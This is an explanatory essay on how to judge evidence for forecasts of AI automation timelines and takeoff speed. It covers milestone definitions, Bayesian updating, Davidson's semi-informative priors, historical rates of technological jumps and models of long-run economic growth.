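# Evidence standards for forecasts of AI takeoff speed and automation timelines

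## What timeline and takeoff forecasts claim, and what evidence does for a forecast

Forecasts of AI automation estimate when AI will be able to do work that people now do, and how quickly it will improve after that. Researchers, companies, prediction platforms and policy institutes publish them, and governments and firms use them to decide when to prepare. Forecasters often focus on the automation of AI research, because AI that could do this research might speed up the development of even better AI.

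Published forecasts differ by decades. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 under one definition of the target and 2116 under another. The gap reflects both real disagreement and differences in what people are forecasting.

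### Dates, durations and use

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI gets from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. A forecast can combine a late timeline with a fast takeoff, such as human-level AI in 2045 and vastly superhuman AI six months later. It can also combine an early timeline with a slow takeoff, such as human-level AI in 2028 followed by twenty years of slow improvement.

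We can't infer from either number when people will use the technology. Capability means what AI systems can do, and deployment means the work people use them for. Sarma and colleagues split the path into three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms build it into common products and workflows. Finally, the effects show up in productivity, labour markets or national security. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

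Tom Davidson, who built an influential model of takeoff in 2023, applies the same split to takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve around the human level, and impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on a particular domain grows. He measures capabilities takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them, whether or not any firm has adopted it. He guessed that this would take roughly three years. He guessed that, if AI does what its developers intend, actual deployment would take ten years to go from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, because new technology normally spreads slowly, workers would resist and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions. He expected a much smaller gap between capability and deployment in AI research,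 because regulation has less effect there and AI companies have strong reasons to use their own systems.

"Takeoff" has more than one definition. As Sarma and colleagues explain, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, calling takeoff "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries and "fast" if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, which most economists would call astonishing. Two people who both predict a "slow" takeoff can therefore expect very different things.

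### How the milestone moves the date

The AI Futures Project sets out the most explicit sequence of milestones in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). An automated coder is an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. A superhuman AI researcher can do all of AI research and development, which also requires what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. The next milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, defined as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

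Small changes of wording matter too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Read literally, this is an easier test than full replacement, because a company might choose to keep the AI and still lose a great deal when the engineers left.

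A single forecaster's dates for different milestones can be years apart. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, put his median for the automated coder at the middle of 2032. He gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60 percent chance that it would follow within three, which leaves 40 percent for it taking longer or never arriving. A report of his forecast that doesn't name the milestone could therefore mislead readers by years. Definitions that require AI to do every economically valuable task, including physical work, push the date later still.

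If a forecast's milestone is vague, nobody can say afterwards whether the forecast came true. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define "powerful AI" more concretely before arguing that the date was too early.

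Fixing the milestone and the year shows where forecasters really disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, lists half a dozen things that people mean by timelines, including when a system with particular abilities arrives, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions stop changing the outcome. He then considers the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and gives it a probability somewhat below 50 percent, while the project puts it above 50 percent. Evidence could settle this fairly narrow dispute.

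### Uplift and acceleration

People often confuse two measures of AI's present effect on research. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of a person or a team. Acceleration is the current pace of capability progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period.

If AI lets every engineer at a company get twice as much done, an uplift of 2, the company's models will not improve twice as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments and the company has no more chips than before. Lifland and colleagues therefore say that a 1.7-fold acceleration of AI progress is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

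An estimate of how much progress has sped up is hard to interpret without the comparison period. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in an earlier period. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI), gives that period as March 2024 to October 2025 and METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the change, since a company can also speed up progress by buying more chips or hiring more people.

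If the pace of progress doubled and then stayed constant, that would also fall short of a fast takeoff. Work that used to take four years would take two. The fast scenarios in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* usually need a feedback loop in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before.

### A forecast is a distribution

In December 2025, Lifland forecast a 10 percent chance of the automated coder arriving by the middle of 2027, 50 percent by the middle of 2032 and 90 percent by 2085. The last two dates are more than fifty years apart, compared with five years for the first two. A long right-hand tail like this is common in AI forecasts because many things could delay a milestone by decades, but it can't arrive before the forecast is made. The median is therefore a poor summary, since people planning for an early arrival and people planning for a late one could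 both correctly cite the same forecast.

Forecasters revise their distributions as they learn more. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had a median of 2027 for AGI at the start of 2025, 2028 by February and the end of 2029 by August. His median for the automated coder then moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 between the December 2025 model and April 2026. These figures shouldn't be combined into one trend, because AGI and the automated coder are different milestones, but the changes within each reflect changes in his views.

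Revising a forecast so often is a fault only if the revisions don't follow the evidence, and there is a standard way to work out how large they should be.

### How evidence changes a probability

The prior is the probability a forecaster gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs such revisions, is simplest in odds:

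new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that AI will fully automate AI research by a given year. A study then reports a result that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. This doubles the odds to 1 to 2 and raises the probability to about 33 percent.

If the result was equally probable either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecaster should stay at 20 percent, however striking the result looks. A record score on a coding test can be widely reported, but if people who expect full automation next year and people who expect it in 2045 both predicted the record, it gives no reason to prefer either view.

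A forecast also depends on the probability the forecaster started with. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves someone from 2 percent to just under 4 percent, and someone else from 60 percent to 75 percent. Both have reasoned correctly and still disagree, so a persistent dispute does not show that one side is ignoring the evidence.

Forecasters can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a forecaster's probability from 20 percent to 50 percent. If the second result comes from the same data as the first, it adds nothing, and the probability should rise only to 33 percent.

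Lifland and colleagues took METR's November estimate to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under 4 percent probability to a speedup that large by November 2026. An unlikely outcome counts against a model only if a rival model gave that outcome a higher probability. If a rival had given this speedup 40 percent, the odds favoring the rival over their model would rise by a factor of at least ten. The increase should be smaller in practice, because they saw only METR's estimate, which has a wide range, and not the true speedup.

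Mowshowitz raises a different objection, that the report's finding should not have surprised people. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its documentation for a new model, and he had already shortened his forecast on evidence of that sort, so the report changed little for him. That seems right for anyone who had believed Anthropic, but a larger revision made sense for those who had discounted its claims, because METR's researchers were a new and more independent source.

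Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a hundred separate claims a 20 percent chance each, around twenty of them should come true. A single outcome reveals little about calibration, since an event given a 20 percent chance can happen without the forecast being wrong. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but nearly useless, so scoring rules reward both calibration and the willingness to depart from the average. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has almost no resolved forecasts to check anyone against, and that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

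### The methods in use

Sarma and colleagues concentrate on four families of quantitative forecast.

| Method | How it produces a date | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Researchers state years or probabilities for milestones | Respondents know the technology, and repeat surveys show opinion shifting | Wording changes the answers, and nobody has a track record on AGI |
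| Forecasting platforms and prediction markets | Platforms combine many people's estimates, sometimes with money at stake | Quick response to news, and good calibration on short-term questions | Questions need narrow criteria, which probably makes the dates earlier |
| Compute-centric models | Modellers estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when developers will have it | Readers can see and dispute the assumptions | Modest changes to uncertain inputs can shift the date by decades |
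| Trend extrapolation | Analysts extend past growth in computing power, test scores or task length | It starts from observed data | It assumes that the trend continues, and test scores may not track general ability |

Their review is a useful overview with some limits. Language models wrote most of the text, which the researchers then checked, and they state that it is not a systematic review. They use historical comparisons and experiments mainly as evidence on disputed points, although both can also produce or correct a forecast directly. Company spending on AI counts as a weak, indirect signal, because the firms that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions.

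Surveys, forecasting platforms and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and the review treats this agreement across independent methods as a stronger signal than any one of them. But the methods may not be very independent, because survey respondents, market traders and modellers all watch the same AI releases and read one another's work. If a single run of impressive results moved all three groups' forecasts, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

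### Four questions to ask of the evidence

Evidence favors a forecast over a rival hypothesis when it is more likely to appear if the forecast is true than if the rival is. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely, and a lot of popular evidence does badly on it. For example, an approaching takeoff would look like AI taking over a growing share of the work in AI research, but Sarma and colleagues observe that the extra automation may simply be what it takes to keep progress at its current pace. Telling these apart would require looking at how fast models improve as well as how much of the work AI does.

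Evidence for a forecast should measure the thing being forecast. Many forecasts use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. The measured horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's own task set, the horizon at 50 percent success is around 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from work inside AI companies. That is a 40- to 60-fold spread for the same systems. Redwood saw little sign that the shortfall on company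 work was growing quickly. By contrast, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that real work lags further behind the projections every month.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce the November estimate, and that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Readers can still give weight to the researchers' conclusions, but they cannot check the redacted evidence for mistakes and must rely on the judgement of people who needed Anthropic's cooperation for access.

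One test of a forecast is whether its method has been right before, and the AI Futures Project has an awkward record on this test. In December 2025 the group moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later than in its April model, a change that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes more to better modelling than to new data. Eleven months later the METR estimate was above almost all of the model's predicted range, and the forecasts jumped earlier again. It would be unfair to single the group out, because publishing full distributions lets critics check its forecasts in a way they can't check a pundit's prediction of "soon". Still, two large corrections in opposite directions within a year are a good reason to widen the range around the model's next date.

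## Base rates from the history of technology

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. Forecasters can use a yearly base rate to calculate the chance of an event over a longer period. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) cites data on notable mathematical conjectures, in which mathematicians had about a 1 in 170 chance of settling an open conjecture in any given year. If AGI arrived at the same rate, the chance of AGI within ten years would be 1 − (169/170)^10, or about 5.7 percent.

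It's not obvious that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. AGI is also a goal that a large scientific field has set itself, and a technology that might transform work, and each description groups it with different past cases, which give a different base rate. This is the reference class problem, which arises because every event belongs to many classes and counting the cases in each doesn't show which class to use. Someone forecasting whether a new vaccine will succeed could count all past vaccines, only those against viruses, or only those made by the same method. A narrower class contains cases more like the new one but fewer of them, so its rate is less reliable.

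AGI poses a further difficulty because nobody has built it. Dividing the number of successes by the years of trying gives an annual chance of zero. The same calculation in 1902 would have given powered flight no chance of succeeding in 1903, the year it was achieved. A usable method has to lower the estimate after repeated failure without reducing it to zero.

### Each year as a trial

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what this person should believe about AGI, by which he means programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

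Tom Davidson's "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines" starts from a rule that Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the fraction of successes as the chance for the next trial. After 64 failed years, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

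Applied to 1956, before any research had happened, Laplace's rule of succession gives an implausibly high 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of time unit, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent.

Davidson therefore replaces the 50 percent with a lower first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of research succeeds. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because he bases that probability on common sense and past technologies, not on the details of AI research.

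Write the first-trial probability as 1/k. In the simplest version of the model, this amounts to one imaginary success in k imaginary trials. After n real failures there has been one success in k + n trials, so the chance for the next year is 1/(k + n). The chance that the next m years all fail is the product

(k + n − 1)/(k + n) × (k + n)/(k + n + 1) × … × (k + n + m − 2)/(k + n + m − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving (k − 1 + n)/(k − 1 + n + m). Subtracting this from 1 gives

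chance of success within the next m years = m/(k − 1 + n + m)

AGI has not been developed in the 70 years since 1956. With k = 300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6 percent.

| First-trial probability | Chance for the next year after 70 failures | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |

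The middle column shows that seventy years of failed promises are weak evidence by themselves that AGI is far away, though sceptics often argue that it must be. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had a 1 in 1000 chance of arriving each year should hardly have changed their mind, because they would have expected seventy years of failure. Someone who started at 1 in 100 should have cut the yearly chance by about 40 percent, which still leaves a more than 5 percent chance of AGI in the next decade. A forecast below 1 percent for the next decade has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would take many centuries.

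The model's two other settings matter less. The first is the date from which to count failures. With k = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, is 4.2 percent if the count starts in 1956 and 4.8 percent if it starts in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. The second is how firmly to hold the starting estimate. Halving the weight of the imaginary trials makes each real failure count for more, which lowers the 4.2 percent to 3.6 percent.

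### Choosing the first-trial probability

The reference class problem comes back when choosing k. Davidson uses four classes and draws a limit or an estimate from each.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
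| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class he lists 11 achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out the fields that failed, he lowers his cautious estimate. To set the limit for transformative technologies, he assumes that history contains two of them, but he concedes that there may have been none with an impact comparable to AGI's. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least.

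A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 2020 estimate of a 12 percent chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/3000 gives about half a percent. Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. A threefold change in the first-trial probability affects the forecast far more than a few more years without AGI.

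A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should work for other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age. If it gave each of them a good chance of arriving soon, the method would predict that many revolutionary technologies would arrive soon. Davidson uses the third class in the table to try to prevent this. He assumes that scientific fields are pursuing ten such technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them will arrive in a decade, which keeps the first-trial probability below about 1/100. The count of ten is a guess, and he has very little confidence in the resulting number.

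### Counting effort instead of years

Treating every year as one trial gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson tries two alternatives, and both raise the forecast.

In one, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He estimates that the number of AI researchers grows by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research as a whole, so each year contains about two and a half times as many trials. The seventy years of failure then count as about 174 ordinary years, and the next ten as about 25. With k = 300, the formula gives 25/(299 + 174 + 25), or about 5 percent for the next decade instead of 2.6. Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but the added chances have the larger effect as long as k is large.

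Davidson's other definition of a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. To link this to research effort, he uses an OpenAI finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings in a period when total researcher-years roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of research effort as worth about five doublings of computing power. He also needs to forecast the size of the largest training run in 2036, and tries costs of $100 million and $100 billion.

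He also tries starting points from biology, such as the computation done by a human brain over thirty years (about 10^24 operations) and by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution (about 10^41). He uses these as rough anchors and doesn't believe either is the true requirement.

As of 2020, his central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 are 4 percent when he counts years, 8 percent when he counts research effort and 15 percent when he counts computing power. He gives each method a starting weight of 30 percent and the remaining 10 percent to AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that assigned the highest probability to AGI before 2020. The combined probability is 8 percent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100.

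He calculated in advance that if 2025 passed without AGI, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 should fall to 4.6 percent. That is the figure to quote from his model today, although anyone repeating the calculation should also replace his 2021 guesses about spending and research growth with current data.

### How often technologies jump

The trial model produces dates. For takeoff speed, the relevant base rate is how often a technology has suddenly jumped ahead of its own trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

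AI Impacts began by gathering about ninety suggested examples of discontinuous progress through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a bounty, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It also searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. Discover reported that the bounty paid between $50 and $500 for a strong case. The researchers then looked for a measurable quantity connected with each suggestion, and dropped or postponed many suggestions for lack of data.

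They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large.

They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Many came from sparse or noisy data, where a point far from the trend line is not very surprising, so a researcher judged whether each jump was a clear break from an established trend. Fourteen large jumps, produced by ten events, met that standard.

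Nuclear weapons are the most famous of the ten. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, while the fastest ships took more than a week. But it transmitted words so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Because the size of the jump depended on the length of the message, a forecaster who asks whether AI progress will jump has to specify how progress is measured.

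The answer also depends on the curve that the researchers expected a trend to follow. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing steadily or exponentially. But naval ships had been growing along a curve that steepened towards infinity, and on that curve the lead shrinks to between 11 and 13 years. An accelerating trend can produce very fast change without a jump, so a low rate of jumps is evidence against a sudden leap in AI but much weaker evidence against a feedback loop that speeds up smoothly.

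Grace reports that an average trend had a large, clear jump in about 0.1 percent of years, but that such jumps supplied about 14 percent of all the progress in a trend. The first figure is the better starting point for estimating the chance that AI will jump ahead next year. For the chance that AI will reach a particular level, such as human-level research ability, through a jump, a better starting point is closer to the second figure, because a single large jump passes many levels at once.

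Both numbers are probably too high for an ordinary technology. The researchers searched for jumps and paid people to suggest them, so they say their results give at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. They may also have missed some jumps, because they studied some trends for only part of their history, but the search for dramatic cases seems likely to have biased the numbers more.

The frequency of jumps also varied with what was measured. The 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job had two jumps between them, neither large. A forecaster who thinks general AI ability belongs with those six should expect fewer jumps than the overall averages suggest. The study's two AI trends are consistent with this. Chess programs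 improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 program that transformed image recognition, was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend, though that trend covered only two years of competition results.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Record superconducting temperatures, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

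### Does AI have a precedent?

Critics of base rates argue that AI is too different from earlier technologies for the comparison to be very informative. Unlike the telegraph or the bomb, AI might help design its successor. Davidson responds by using several imperfect reference classes and checking whether they bound the probability from above and below. Base rates are still worth using, because a forecaster who rejects them all still starts from some probability but leaves it unexplained. The resulting estimate may be inaccurate, though, and if AI really has no precedent, the range should be wider in both directions. The objection therefore doesn't by itself favor an early date.

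Other critics object to modeling research as a series of trials. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, argued that research has no clear first trial and that assigning a probability to one makes no sense. Real research builds up in stages, and AGI was surely less likely to be developed in 1957 than in 1987. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about fifty years their yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

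They agree because they include no assumption about how many steps remain. If a forecaster knows that several separate problems are still unsolved, the estimated probability can be much lower. Davidson gives an example in which three independent problems have each resisted 64 years of work. Even with Laplace's optimistic starting point, the chance of solving all three by 2036 is 0.8 percent, compared with 20 percent if a single problem remains.

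### History against direct evidence

The trial model's more serious limitation is that it leaves out all evidence of what AI systems can do. Davidson excludes this evidence deliberately and offers the result as a starting point. In 2021 he thought the model's near-term chances of AGI were too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. Evidence since then may support higher chances, because few people who expected AGI to take another three centuries would have predicted Redwood Research's results on easily checked software tasks.

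Bayes' rule shows how far such evidence could move the base rate. Suppose that everything known about current AI is 20 times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. The three starting points of 0.9, 2.6 and 5.6 percent then become about 16, 35 and 54 percent, so the choice of reference class still matters a lot. If the evidence is 500 times as likely, they become about 82, 93 and 97 percent, and the choice hardly matters.

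The base rate is most useful for showing how strong the evidence for a bold forecast must be. With k = 300, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 370. To make the odds even, evidence would have to be 369 times as likely if AGI were coming that year as if it weren't. Direct observation can provide evidence that strong, unlike a single good benchmark result. The base rate does little to settle disputes between forecasters who expect AGI in 2030 and in 2045, because the model spreads probability smoothly over time rather than concentrating it in one decade. It also can't separate nearby milestones. Davidson says his judgements about k would probably not change if AGI were defined to be slightly easier or harder to achieve, and the base rate may be too coarse to distinguish an automated coder from a superhuman AI researcher.

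Outsiders can check this kind of forecast more easily than most because Davidson published his formula, his inputs and a tool for changing them. But the method has no track record. He suggested testing it on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to transform the century, to see whether its probabilities would have been well calibrated, but left the test for future work.

Anyone who updates one of these priors on direct evidence can easily count that evidence twice. The 15 percent estimate from computing power already assumes that training runs will keep growing quickly, so growth at that pace is no reason to raise the estimate.

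## Base rates from economic growth and the spread of inventions

Two more base rates come from economic history. World economic growth has sped up enormously over the last ten thousand years, which makes another speed-up from AI easier to believe. But major inventions have usually taken decades to spread, which suggests that AI will change most people's work slowly.

Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson finds no sign that this growth is accelerating. He asks whether AI could push growth in world output above 30 percent a year, which he calls explosive growth. World output would then double in under three years, compared with 19 years for its last doubling, from 2000 to 2019.

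### Growth that rises with size

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the long acceleration with two assumptions. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and any number of people can use an idea once somebody has it, so technology improves faster when there are more people. For most of history, better technology also led to more people rather than richer people. Together these give

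population growth rate = a constant × population

Under Kremer's equation, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the population does. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, rather than the same time as in ordinary exponential growth. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used an equation of this kind to predict, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

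Kremer tested the equation on estimates of world population from one million BC, when there were about 125,000 people, to 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. In the best-fitting line, annual growth rises by about 0.52 percentage points for each extra billion people, and the line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. It overestimates growth at the end of the period. For the 4.45 billion people alive in 1980, it predicts growth of 2.3 percent a year, but the actual rate was 1.8 percent. Kremer expected growth to fall below the line because people have fewer children once they become rich enough. His full model therefore predicts slowing population growth and gives no date for an explosion.

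He also ran a test that relies less on guesses about ancient populations. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time contact resumed. As predicted, the Old World led in 1500, followed by the Americas and then Australia, while the Tasmanians had no boomerangs or fire-making and the people of Flinders Island had died out. But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in much more than size.

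*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses the value of world output instead of population. Its series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. In Roodman's model, the growth rate equals a constant times output raised to some power, with random shocks that affect all later growth. A power of 0 would give exponential growth, and a power of 1 would match Kremer's equation. Roodman later gave his estimate as about 0.55 in an online discussion. At that value, each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the last, so output still becomes infinite in finite time. He estimates that the median date for this is 2047, and the 95 percent confidence range for that median extends 16 years either side.

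That range shows only how uncertain the median explosion date is if the equation is right, not when an explosion would happen. Roodman also found evidence that the equation is wrong. He fitted the model to the data before a given date and compared the next figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90 percent of the simulations, while the four figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, its errors would be randomly high or low, without runs like these.

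Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. When he added natural resources that economic activity could use up to his model, output soared and then crashed. He takes the models as evidence that growth is unstable over the long run, and thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another economic explosion if the historical pattern continues.

### The feedback behind the acceleration

The standard growth model, developed by the economist Robert Solow, doesn't produce explosive growth, because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the world becomes. Roodman considers an economy in which people can also invest in technology. Suppose it has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, because there are in effect two copies of the economy. Doubling technology as well doubles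 output again, to four units.

Investment is now four times as large, so in the next generation each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, rising from 2 to 6. Tripling all the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

The example works only if labour grows along with output. That was roughly true when extra food meant extra people, but it stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. This change is a good explanation of why growth has levelled off, and also the main reason to think AI might be different. If AI could do nearly all the work that people do, firms could spend their profits on chips to run more AI workers, and the number of workers would again depend on output.

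### A sequence of jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson treats the same history as a few long periods, each with a steady growth rate, rather than as a smooth acceleration. He fitted three exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC, with a parameter for how abruptly one curve takes over from another.

| Mode of growth | Time for output to double | Became dominant |
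|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The six-year doubling time in the last row looks odd, because output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained that the world was still halfway through a slow change from farming to industry. In Roodman's somewhat different series, output took 19 years to double up to 2019, so there is little sign yet of six-year doublings.

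Each new growth mode was more than a hundred times faster than the last. If the next one sped up by a similar factor, the economy would double every one to three weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but it comes from just three ratios, and one of them compares early human growth with the growth of animal brains over hundreds of millions of years, which is not economic growth.

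His dates are even less certain. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming era did, the next growth mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. The comparison with animal brains gives 2072, and another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he forecasts only a change within a century or so to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

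Hanson checked how his method would have performed in the past. Using only data up to 1900, his preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. A simpler version that he liked less predicted 35-fold growth. Few long-run forecasts would be as accurate as the simpler version's, but someone in 1900 who applied Hanson's later preferences would have chosen the less accurate model.

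### Whether ancient data can decide

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the figures for ancient times are too poor to show steady acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best archaeological data he found were a slightly poor fit for steady acceleration. Growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single change at that time explains the evidence at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years.

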